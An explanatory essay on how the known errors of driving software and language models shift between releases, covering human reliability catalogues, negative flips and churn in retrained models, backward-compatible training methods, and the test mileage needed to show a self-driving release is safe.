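# How the errors of driving software and language models change from one release to the next

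## Error catalogues and what a new release does to them

Automated driving systems do all of the driving within set limits, without a human driver. Large language models generate text from patterns they learned in training. People who rely on either have to plan around its mistakes. One way is to keep an error catalogue, which is a written record of the known errors of an operator (the person or system doing the task), the conditions in which they occur and, where known, their rates. Industries that depend on human operators have kept such records since the 1960s.

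Those industries seldom had to deal with a changing set of errors, but developers of driving systems and language models regularly replace them with a new release, meaning one fixed version of the software as people use it. The new release may remove some of the recorded errors and add others, even when it performs better on average. Developers try to keep up by rerunning their old tests on each release, but how much of the change those tests catch is an open question in both fields.

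### What a catalogue of human error contains

The best-known catalogue of human error grew out of data on human performance that Swain and his colleagues at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, collected in the 1960s, mainly to support the reliable assembly of warheads. Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), later moved to nuclear power. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in draft in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983. Such handbooks list types of task and give each a probability of error. According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note from an oil and gas industry group, all of these methods rest on the principles that any task can fail even under the best conditions and that worse conditions make failure more likely.

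A second method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams first proposed in 1985, is simple enough to work through by hand. An analyst matches the job to one of nine generic task types, each with a base probability of error, and then checks which of 38 "error-producing conditions" are present. Each condition has a multiplier, the largest factor by which it can raise the base probability. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give the multiplier as about 17 for a person unfamiliar with the task, about 11 for time pressure, 1.4 for boredom and 1.2 for ill health.

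Few conditions apply in full, so the analyst also judges, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each one does. The estimate is then

P = B × [(M₁ − 1) × a₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × a₂ + 1] × …

where B is the base probability, M the multiplier of a condition and a the analyst's judgement of how fully it applies. Suppose a control-room task has a base probability of 1 in 100 (a round number, for the arithmetic) and the analyst puts time pressure at 0.4. The time-pressure term comes to (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the probability of error rises to 5 in 100. If the person is also fairly new to the task, at 0.25 of the full effect, unfamiliarity contributes (17 − 1) × 0.25 + 1, which is 5 again, and the estimate reaches 25 in 100. With both conditions in full force the product would be 1.87. No probability can exceed 1, so the analyst has to cap it.

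The result depends heavily on those judged fractions, and the method is better for comparing situations than for predicting an exact rate. Still, each entry ties a kind of task or a condition to a number that describes people in general. An analyst can apply a figure from 1985 to control room staff who started work later, assuming they err much as their predecessors did.

### How long the entries last

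Bell and Williams checked HEART's figures against thirty years of new research. Of about 25,000 papers, they kept the 180 that reported usable error data from at least ten participants per condition who resembled a working population. They raised the multipliers for six of HEART's 38 conditions and left the other 32 unchanged. The largest increase was for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings, whose multiplier rose from 1.2 to 3. The multiplier for high emotional stress rose from 1.3 to 2. They also added two conditions. Distraction or interruption has a multiplier of up to 4, and time of day has a factor of 2.4 between the most reliable hour (around four in the afternoon) and the least reliable (around three in the morning).

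This is a good record for a table from 1985, although the count of 32 makes it look somewhat better than it is, because Bell and Williams kept a multiplier both when new evidence supported it and when they found no new evidence. They concede that nobody knows whether lack of exercise, one of the original conditions, affects reliability at all. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his firm paid for part of the work. Others have also seen a need for updating. When staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, built a newer method, they made their own extensive search of the literature for human error data.

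Road crashes allow another comparison over a similar span. In the 1970s a team from Indiana University investigated crashes in one county of the state. Their *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979) reported a human factor as a probable cause in 92.6% of the crashes they studied in depth. Three decades later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published its *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), for which researchers went to the scene of each crash. They assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 5,096 of 5,471 crashes, or 93%. NHTSA's later summary, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), gives a national estimate of 94%, plus or minus 2.2 points.

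The figures of 92.6% and 93% are close but hard to compare, because the two studies counted different things. The Indiana team could name several causes for one crash, and it also cited the environment in 33.8% of cases and the vehicle in 12.6%. NHTSA's researchers normally assigned a single critical reason, often the last failure before the crash, and NHTSA warns that this is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. They assigned only about 2% of crashes to the vehicle, but they had inspected the vehicles mostly from outside, so the fall from 12.6% is weak evidence that cars became more reliable. The human share will also be high as long as people drive all the cars, whatever mistakes they make.

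A better test is the error profile, which is the distribution of an operator's errors over kinds of error and kinds of situation. The Indiana team identified improper lookout, excessive speed, inattention, improper evasive action and internal distraction (by something inside the car) as the major human causes. In the later survey, among crashes with a driver-related critical reason, the most frequent entry was inadequate surveillance (the driver failed to look, or looked and did not see), at 20.3%. Driving too fast for the conditions or for a curve made up 13.3%, and internal distraction 10.7%. The categories do not match exactly, and the Indiana sample came from one small area. Even so, an engineer who had designed a warning system around the Indiana list would have found little surprising in the later one.

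NHTSA itself called the Indiana data "seriously outdated" because vehicles had changed and drivers now had dashboard electronics for entertainment, navigation and communication.

The mobile phone supports that judgement. Internal distraction was already a leading cause in the 1970s, when hardly any car had a phone, but phones gave drivers a new and very common distraction. The US National Safety Council's *Distracted Driving* reports that the share of drivers handling an electronic device rose from 2.2% in 2015 to 4.5% in 2024. The figures come from NHTSA, which interprets them as the share of drivers handling a device at an average moment of daylight. The trend excludes 2021 because that year's count wrongly included drivers using the car's built-in screen.

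How much harm this added is harder to establish. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* lists 404 fatal crashes in which cellphone use was reported as a distraction, with 437 deaths. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cautions in *Distracted driving* that there is no reliable estimate of how many crashes distracted drivers cause. Studies of everyday driving consistently link handling a phone to higher risk, but the evidence on talking is mixed. According to NSC, fatal crashes involving distraction fell by nearly 9% between 2015 and 2024, so the doubling in phone handling did not bring a matching rise in recorded deaths.

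A catalogue from 1979 would therefore have listed this error under the right heading, but with the wrong conditions and rate. Catalogues of human error do go out of date, but this change spread from driver to driver over many years, slowly enough for yearly surveys to track it.

### Why a machine's catalogue ages differently

People often argue for automation by claiming that human error plays a part in about ninety percent of crashes. Smith (2013), in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*, accepted this claim as a starting point for discussion but objected to ending the discussion there, partly because automation "shifts some error from driver to designer".

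When a company wirelessly sends a new driving release to its fleet, every car that installs it has in effect changed drivers. One person's bad habit at the wheel, by contrast, barely changes the error profile of the whole driving population. Likewise, when a provider replaces the language model behind a service, everyone who uses that service faces the new model's errors, whether or not they noticed the switch. Corrections spread just as fast, which is an advantage over retraining human drivers one at a time. But an ability can also disappear from the entire fleet at once, as the robotaxi company Waymo found in 2025 with its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses.

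An error catalogue for a machine therefore has to name the release it describes. Its entries may well hold for the next release too, but the old HEART figures can be trusted because new staff are people like the old staff, and that reason does not apply when a new release changes the operator itself. Retraining a model to fix one kind of error can change its other answers, since they all depend on the same learned parameters.

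### Regressions and negative flips

Engineers call an error a regression if an earlier release handled the same case correctly. To find regressions, they run a stored set of tests, called a regression suite, on every new release. On a single test item, a change from right to wrong is a negative flip, and a change from wrong to right is a positive flip.

The abilities lost in a flip can be ordinary. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of several language models whose parameters are public. One of these is Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked about the loudest animal on Earth, version 2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but version 3 answered the howler monkey. In a school arithmetic problem, a teacher gives five classes on each weekday and eight on Saturday,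 each with 15 students who pay $15. The old version reached the correct weekly total of $7,425. The new one gave $2,925, which is the total if the five weekday classes are counted once instead of five times. Sheng and Lu picked these cases afterwards as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common flips are.

The negative flip rate is the share of items the old version got right that the new version gets wrong, or Pr(new wrong | old right). Some researchers divide by all the items in the test instead, which gives a smaller number for the same changes.

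On a test of 100 items, the old version might get 80 right and the new version 85, with 11 positive flips (wrong to right) and 6 negative flips (right to wrong).

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The negative flip rate is 6/80, or 7.5%. With all items as the denominator, it is 6%. Both numbers look small, and the release is an improvement because accuracy rose by five points.

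The same table looks worse to someone who works from a catalogue. The old catalogue lists 20 errors. The update fixed 11 of them, so a user who still double-checks those answers is wasting effort. The new version makes 15 errors, of which 9 are in the catalogue and 6 (40%) are on items that the user had good reason to trust.

No one could have worked this out from the gain in accuracy alone, which is the number of positive flips minus the number of negative ones (11 − 6 = 5). The score would also have risen from 80 to 85 with 5 positive flips and no negative ones, in which case the old catalogue would still cover all 15 of the new version's errors, or with 20 positive and 15 negative flips, in which case it would cover none of them.

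A flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An answer can also change from one wrong value to another, or from one correct wording to another. Churn is the number of outputs that change in any of these ways between two versions. In the example, it is at least 17 and may be much higher.

Rates of this size occur in practice. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within model families, each of which raised average accuracy across their tests by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions had between 43 and 125 correct solutions usable for the comparison, and each new version failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. Dividing the fewest failures by the most solutions gives a negative flip rate of at least 8%. On a larger set of 500 programming problems, the same calculation gives a minimum of nearly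 6%. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the low counts make the rate for any single update imprecise.

The example also shows that a regression suite must include items the old version got right. If the developer stores only the 20 items from the old catalogue, rerunning them on the new version will reveal the 11 repairs and the 9 remaining errors but miss all 6 regressions. Those are among the other 80 items, because a regression can occur only where the old version was right. With 100 items, the developer can rerun them all. But nobody has a complete list of what a driving system or a language model does correctly, so the developer of one has to choose which of its successes to test again.

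## 2015–2021: Why retraining a model moves its errors

A developer could easily choose those successes if each change to a model affected only the cases that prompted it. In ordinary software, engineers come close to this by dividing a program into parts with limited connections, so that repairing one part does not affect the others. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, Google engineers with long experience of live systems, warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning does not allow such clean divisions. They called this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

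### Entanglement between inputs

A trained model combines its inputs through weights, and training sets all the weights together. When one input changes, the best weights for the others may change too. Sculley and colleagues called this entanglement.

Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a road by averaging two equally noisy thermometers, A and B, and warns of ice when the estimate is below zero. An engineer replaces A with an instrument that has a third of the noise and retrains the model. Training now gives A a weight of about 0.9 and B only 0.1, even though B hasn't changed. The estimate improves on most days, but on a few clear mornings the sun warms the spot where A sits, and A reads 5 degrees too high, as the old instrument did. If the road is at −3°C then, A reads 2 and B reads −3. The old model would have estimated −0.5 and warned of ice, but the retrained model estimates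 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5 and gives no warning.

The principle also covers adding or removing an input, sampling the training data differently and changing when training stops. Even an improvement can do harm. If a model has learned to compensate for an input that reads too high, and another team quietly fixes that input, the model keeps compensating for an error that no longer exists. Similarly, if developers build a small model to correct an existing one, later improving the original can make the combined result worse because the correction no longer fits.

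Sculley and colleagues described these effects from experience and did not measure them, so the principle alone is not enough to estimate how many answers a typical change will alter.

### Churn and the cost of proving an improvement

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, most of whom also worked at Google, measured churn, the percentage of cases in which two models gave different answers. Their classifiers chose between only two answers, so every change was a flip from one to the other.

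They gave the example of an old classifier with 90% accuracy and a new one with 91%. Churn is 1% if the new classifier only fixes errors, but 19% if it fixes every old error and makes new ones on 9% of cases.

High churn makes an improvement harder to prove. With churn of 1%, all the differences are improvements, and a developer needs to check only about ten to be confident that the new version is better. With churn of 19%, only 10 in 19 are improvements, and the developer needs to check almost 1,000. An ordinary test set may not contain enough differences. If a small change affects 0.1% of predictions, a test set of 10,000 items will contain about ten differences, and at least nine would have to be improvements for the developer to be confident.

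Developers therefore often run both versions on a very large number of examples without known answers, collect the cases where the versions disagree, and have people judge a sample of those. This also helps with keeping a catalogue of errors. Correct answers are needed only to decide which changes are regressions.

### Equally good models with different errors

Churn occurs even when the developer changes nothing on purpose. A neural network starts training from random weights and usually processes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights, though often with almost the same score. Researchers call such a problem underspecified because many different models do equally well on the data and the training objective. These models make about the same number of errors, but partly on different cases, and standard training does nothing to keep a new model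 correct on the cases its predecessor got right.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon measured this effect in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). They compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy correctly labelled 78.3% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, but the two disagreed on 10.4% of all the test photographs. If one copy was right in every disagreement, replacing one with the other would change 5.2% of the labels from right to wrong and another 5.2% from wrong to right. The true figures may be lower, since the copies can also disagree by giving different wrong labels.

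Yan and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice and counted the flips directly. The two copies had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. The paper reported that on 6.44% of all images, the earlier copy was right and the later copy was wrong. That is 9.2% of the images the earlier copy labelled correctly, and more than a fifth of the later copy's errors.

The two copies' errors still overlapped. If they had been independent, the later copy would have failed on about 30% of the images the earlier copy got right, or 21% of all images. The actual figure, 6.44%, is less than a third of that. After a retraining of this kind, most of the new model's errors are ones the old model also made, but a list of the old errors doesn't help predict the rest.

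Retraining also moves the errors of language software. In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) studied models that output a structure, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, produced a negative flip rate of at least 1.55%.

A developer can guess where the next release may regress by looking at cases on which equally good models disagree. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) compares these cases with those whose predictions change after an update to the training data, and finds that the disagreements often include most of the changes. A developer could therefore train several versions before a release and add the cases on which they disagree to the regression suite, provided the released version gets them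 right.

Such a suite would still miss some regressions. Yan and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the spread of predictions within a group of models. Images with negative flips had fairly high uncertainty, but the estimate did not separate them clearly from other images. *ELODI* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, reports that some flips are mistakes made with high confidence.

### How a more accurate update can make a team worse

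People who work with a model learn when to distrust it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to that knowledge when the model changes, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*.

Hired online workers played a game in which a computer assistant called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's answer or do the work by hand. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents. Working by hand always gave the right result but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0).

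Workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. They couldn't learn to judge the objects directly, because the game assigned the correct answers at random. The objects varied in features such as colour, shape and size, and Marvin failed according to a rule, for instance on every blue square. Workers saw their reward after each object, so they could gradually work out the rule. They found this easier when the rule involved fewer features and had no random exceptions.

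Each game had 150 objects. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers, the rule for when Marvin failed stayed the same. A second group received a compatible update, which introduced no new errors (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares). For a third group, the new rule included objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. The compatible update raised scores. The third group then scored lower than workers whose Marvin had not been updated, even though the third group's Marvin was more accurate. This disruption passed as the workers learned the new rule.

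The payoffs help explain the loss. A worker who knew the old rule perfectly would accept Marvin's answer on 80 of every 100 objects and earn $3.20. In the most extreme incompatible update, all 15 of Marvin's new errors fall among those 80. If the worker keeps following the old rule, 65 good answers earn $2.60 and 15 bad ones lose $2.40, for a total of 20 cents. Marvin now handles the blue squares correctly, but the worker gains nothing because they still do those by hand. Once the worker has learned the new rule, they earn $3.40 per 100 objects, only 20 cents more than with the old Marvin.

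Bansal and colleagues set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes work, and a milder penalty would have reduced the loss from the disruption. Unlike the players, a doctor can also sometimes recognise a bad recommendation from experience. The game therefore shows that an accuracy gain can hurt a team, but the size of the loss does not carry over to hospitals or cars.

To measure how well an update preserves what users have learned, they proposed a compatibility score:

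C = (items both versions get right) / (items the old version gets right)

The score is 1 when the update adds no errors and 0 when it loses every old success. It equals 1 minus the negative flip rate. In the 100-item example from the previous section, it is 74/80, or 0.925.

They then trained two kinds of model for each of three tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults), first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. All six models improved on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. The lowest score was for a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, which improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on the ranking measure but got wrong 60% of the cases it had previously got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a far bigger step than most updates, and the early models were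 poor, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical release.

### Negative flips in larger updates

Most developers retrain to introduce an improvement, such as a larger network. When Yan and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, which has about twice as many parameters, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 30.24% to 25.85%. Negative flips still affected 4.89% of all images, or 7% of those ResNet-18 had classified correctly. These figures imply that positive flips affected about 9.3% of images, so the upgrade introduced roughly one new error for every two it repaired. Even replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker network, with ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of images.

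*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found regressions in text models across the tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Cai and colleagues found that up to three in ten of an updated model's errors were regressions, and that the negative flip rate could exceed the gain in accuracy. Replacing the underlying pretrained language model caused more regressions than adding training data, and switching to a different type of model caused more than keeping the same type.

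These models were small by today's standards, but the mechanism does not depend on size. Sheng and Lu found the same pattern when they compared later language models.

### Training a new model to keep old successes

Ordinary training ignores the old model, so the obvious remedy is to include it. Cormier and colleagues did this by changing the training labels. Where the old classifier was right, the new one trained towards a blend of the correct label and the old classifier's output. Where the old one was wrong, the new one trained towards a weakened version of the correct label. This reduced churn in all nine combinations of three datasets and three types of classifier, generally by about 20% and in one case by 46%. Accuracy stayed within about half a point of the ordinary update's, and the largest loss was 0.4 points. However, relying too heavily on the old model reduced accuracy, sharply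 in one experiment.

Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors. Training minimises L + λD, where L is the usual training loss, D is the same loss counted again on the examples the old model got right, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives to compatibility. They could usually raise compatibility considerably with little drop in performance, but raising it further reduced performance more noticeably.

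Another method is distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce an existing model's outputs, including how strongly it favours each answer. Ordinary distillation also passes on the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore used a method they call focal distillation, which gives more weight to examples the old model got right. In the best setting, these counted six times as much as examples it got wrong. Copying the old model only on examples it got right worked much worse, and so did raising their weight too far.

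They also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Averaging cancels many of the chance differences between individual models, so two ensembles differ less than two single models. The table below gives the results for training ResNet-18 twice on ImageNet. The last column shows how many of the new version's errors would be missing from a catalogue of the old version's errors.

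| Method | Negative flips (% of all images) | Error rate of the new version (%) | New version's errors missing from the old catalogue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.44 | 30.29 | 21 |
| Extra penalty on new errors | 5.72 | 29.34 | 19 |
| Ordinary distillation | 3.90 | 31.12 | 13 |
| Focal distillation | 2.35 | 30.47 | 8 |
| Ensembles of 16 models | 1.70 | 25.98 | 7 |

The ensembles had the best results in every column but used 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, and both the old and the new version had to be ensembles. Yan and colleagues considered this impractical for large services, and *ELODI* was an attempt to get the same benefit from a single model. Entanglement also returns if a developer updates an ensemble's members one at a time. Sculley and colleagues had pointed out that improving one member can make the whole ensemble less accurate if that member's remaining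 errors then coincide more often with those of the others.

The penalty on new errors did little here, and on a collection of plant and animal photographs it raised negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07% of images. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the same penalty had worked better than imitating the old model, probably because the old models there were weak. They had learned from only 200 examples, and their confidence was a poor guide for a new model to copy. In Yan and colleagues' test, the old and new models were equally good.

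Focal distillation reduces accuracy only slightly in the table, but the loss is greater when the update is larger. In the upgrade to ResNet-50, it reduced negative flips from 4.89% to 2.92% of images and raised the error rate by 0.7 points. When the update also included more training data, it reduced negative flips from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate from 23.81% to 27.90%, losing about a third of the accuracy the update would otherwise have gained. Distillation helped least when the new model had to learn 500 extra categories. At best, it then reduced negative flips from 8.05% to 7.07%.

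### MUSCLE and language models

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, 2024) adapted distillation to language models. Developers often take a general model and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for one task. When they replace the general model, they have to train a new adapter, and results on the task can regress even if they follow the same procedure. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, Meta's earlier model family, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of all questions went from right to wrong, which is 14% of those the old model had answered correctly.

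MUSCLE starts from the new version's adapter and trains it further to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Training pulls the adapter's output towards the new model's when its prediction is correct, and towards the old model's when it is wrong. The finished system runs only the new model with the adjusted adapter, so it takes no more computation to run than an ordinary update. The table shows some of the results, with negative flips again as a share of all questions. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and Phi is a family of small models from Microsoft.

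| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update (%) | Accuracy, MUSCLE (%) | Negative flips, ordinary update (%) | Negative flips, MUSCLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.91 | 79.53 | 10.27 | 6.10 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.02 | 77.86 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 33.09 | 36.66 | 8.49 | 7.58 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.18 | 50.68 | 5.88 | 4.17 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.02 | 26.99 | 2.01 | 1.97 |

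MUSCLE worked best when the two versions had similar accuracy. On the Llama update, it cut negative flips on HellaSwag by 40% and raised accuracy by more than six points. Part of that reduction reflects fewer errors overall, but negative flips also fell as a share of errors, from 38% to 30%. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combines knowledge from both versions, but the gain may also come from an extra round of training that the ordinary adapter did not have.

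When the old model was much weaker than the new one, MUSCLE had few correct answers to preserve and could reduce accuracy. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and training its successor to behave more like it lowered accuracy by three points while preventing almost no flips.

Echterhoff and colleagues also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, which the negative flip rate leaves out. They argue that users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake, so replacing it with a different one is also disruptive. MUSCLE reduced these changes for the Llama update, but much less for the Phi models.

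The method needs training data for each task and access to the weights of both versions, so a customer who can use a model only through a provider's service cannot apply it. Echterhoff and colleagues left out updates that change the model's token vocabulary, such as the one from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

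## 2016–2025: How much driving evidence survives a software update

A company that develops driving software has full access to both the old and new versions and can compare them on as many stored cases as it likes. But the worst errors are too rare for any affordable test to measure how often they occur. By the time a fleet has driven far enough to measure this, the company may have released several newer versions, so it has to decide how much weight to give miles driven on earlier ones.

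### How many miles it takes to show that a release is safe

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The simplest case is a test without a single failure. Suppose a release has the same small probability F of a failure on every mile, and what happens on one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below F, the cars need to drive so far that a release with rate F would have had only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

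e^(−Fn) = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the cars need to drive about three times the average distance between failures. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles or so, so the cars need to drive about 275 million miles.

In October 2025, NHTSA (2025) put Waymo's fleet at about 2,000 cars and its driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would need about 137 weeks to drive 275 million miles. A release in use for six months would cover less than a fifth of that distance. The table applies the formula to more frequent events, using the human rates from Kalra and Paddock and two invented driving errors.

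| Event | Rate | Event-free miles for 95% confidence | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, human rate | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 137 weeks |
| Driving error | 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| Reported injury, human rate | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 14 days |
| Driving error | 1 per million miles | 3 million | 10 days |
| Reported crash, human rate | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 6 days |

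By the same formula, an error that occurs once per million miles has a 95% chance of appearing within three million miles, or about ten days. Ordinary driving can therefore keep a catalogue of frequent errors current for each release, provided that someone notices them. Crashes are hard to miss, but a car that breaks a traffic rule without crashing may attract no attention. NHTSA learned from a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus, and it gave its mileage figure when it opened an investigation into the incident.

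Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. By NHTSA's figures, a Waymo car averages about 1,000 miles a week, roughly a quarter of the weekly mileage implied by Kalra's calculation, so 10,000 Waymo cars would need about 27 weeks.

These distances are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Real fleets have crashes, so the comparison is with human drivers' crash rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet whose true rate is 20% lower than human drivers' would have to drive to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. It would need 65 million miles for reported crashes and 11 billion for deaths. At Waymo's 2025 pace, that is about 32 weeks for crashes and more than a century for deaths.

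Comparing one release with the next takes even longer, because both crash rates are uncertain. If two releases had crash rates near the human rate that differed from each other by 20%, the same method would require roughly 146 million miles of driving on each. As the cars improve, there are also fewer crashes to compare.

The assumption that miles are independent is also doubtful, since many cover the same streets in the same conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that an assessor with such doubts eventually loses confidence even if no failure occurs, because a long clean record may only mean that the miles were alike.

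### Whether a change resets the count

The formula assumes that the software does not change. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, asked whether a software change invalidates earlier testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the cars ran the version the claim is about, and that each version needs some road testing.

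The experiments on retraining give this position some support, since retrained models made new errors even when nobody had tried to change anything. But under the strict position, a company can gather little evidence about fatal failures before each update. A release that drives two million miles a week for six weeks covers 12 million miles. If it had no fatal failures, the company could claim at 95% confidence only that they occur less than once in four million miles. That limit is about 23 times the human death rate, and the count of miles would restart at the next update.

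A company can preserve more evidence by dividing the system so that an update changes only part of it. Koopman and Wagner proposed separating the most complex driving functions from simpler safety functions that monitor them. If the company retrains only the complex part, earlier tests of the monitor remain relevant.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider a similar argument, that a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, might keep the overall failure rate nearly constant while the learned parts change. They accept this only as a first approximation, because a new version of the learned part also makes different mistakes for the subsystem to catch. A subsystem that reliably stopped the car after the old release's errors may not respond to some of the new ones. Evidence about the subsystem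 therefore depends partly on the learned part it was tested with, even if the subsystem itself hasn't changed.

### What confidence in an improvement is worth

Engineers rarely release software that they expect to be worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much that expectation justifies. Their model suits a safety system in a nuclear plant, which has to respond correctly to each demand, such as a signal to shut down the reactor. A new system takes over the same task in the same environment. The assessor knows something about how often the old system failed and has confidence c that the new one is no worse:

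P(new failure probability ≤ old failure probability) = c

The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, requires the assessor to state only the few beliefs they can defend. It then uses the complete set of beliefs that is compatible with those few and leads to the worst prediction. It assumes that the test runs are independent and representative of real use.

In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as 11%, because the new system might fail every time if either belief is wrong. Ten successful runs reduce this worst case to about 0.5%, and 1,000 runs to 0.104%. After 10,000 runs it is 0.1%, and further testing can't reduce it, because both beliefs would be true if each system failed on exactly 1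 in 1,000 demands.

The assessor can get below this floor by arguing that the old system may have been much better. If there is also a 50% chance that it had no faults, 10,000 successful runs bring the worst case down to about 4 in 100,000. This belief can be reasonable for a simple shutdown system, but it is much harder to defend for driving software with a known list of errors.

In the model used by Littlewood and colleagues, even a small doubt about the improvement can greatly reduce what a cautious assessor can conclude from testing. With a fuller description of the old system and certainty that the new one is no worse, 100,000 successful runs support a failure probability of about 2.6 in 100,000. A standard calculation that ignores the old system would require 175,000 runs for that figure. With only 90% confidence in the improvement, the same 100,000 runs support no better than 11 in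 100,000, for which the standard calculation requires just 40,394. The comparison is rough, because one method gives an expected value and the other a limit at 99% confidence, and the researchers chose their numbers arbitrarily.

They also warn that it is too optimistic to take the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting point for the new one and then update it with new tests, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The new system might have improved only from very bad to fairly bad. Tests are less likely to expose a fairly bad system, so passing them is weaker evidence than this method assumes.

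Zhao and colleagues, who include three of the four authors of the nuclear work, applied the method to cars. For a record without fatal failures, their result reduces to

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where p is the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, ε is a stricter rate that the engineers were aiming for, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that they achieved it. Suppose that p is the human death rate, the engineers aimed for a hundredth of it, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. The car then needs about 69 million miles without a fatal failure for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor starts at 50%, it needs about 273 million, almost the same as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation (although the two kinds of confidence have different meanings).

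An assessor can base θ partly on the record of earlier, similar systems, so an old release can help a new one. But Waymo would still need about 35 weeks to drive 69 million miles, and the saving depends entirely on how well the assessor can defend the 90%. Zhao and colleagues also modelled an update directly, with separate failure rates before and after it. In their model, the old miles counted in full only if the assessor was certain that the new version was no worse. If the assessor was 80% confident of this, the new version needed far more testing.

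*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) examines how much old evidence still counts when a system moves to a new operating environment, a problem with much the same mathematics as a software update. In its example, with 90% confidence that the new setting was no harder, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting replaced about 120 in the new one, so each old scenario counted for roughly an eighth of a new one.

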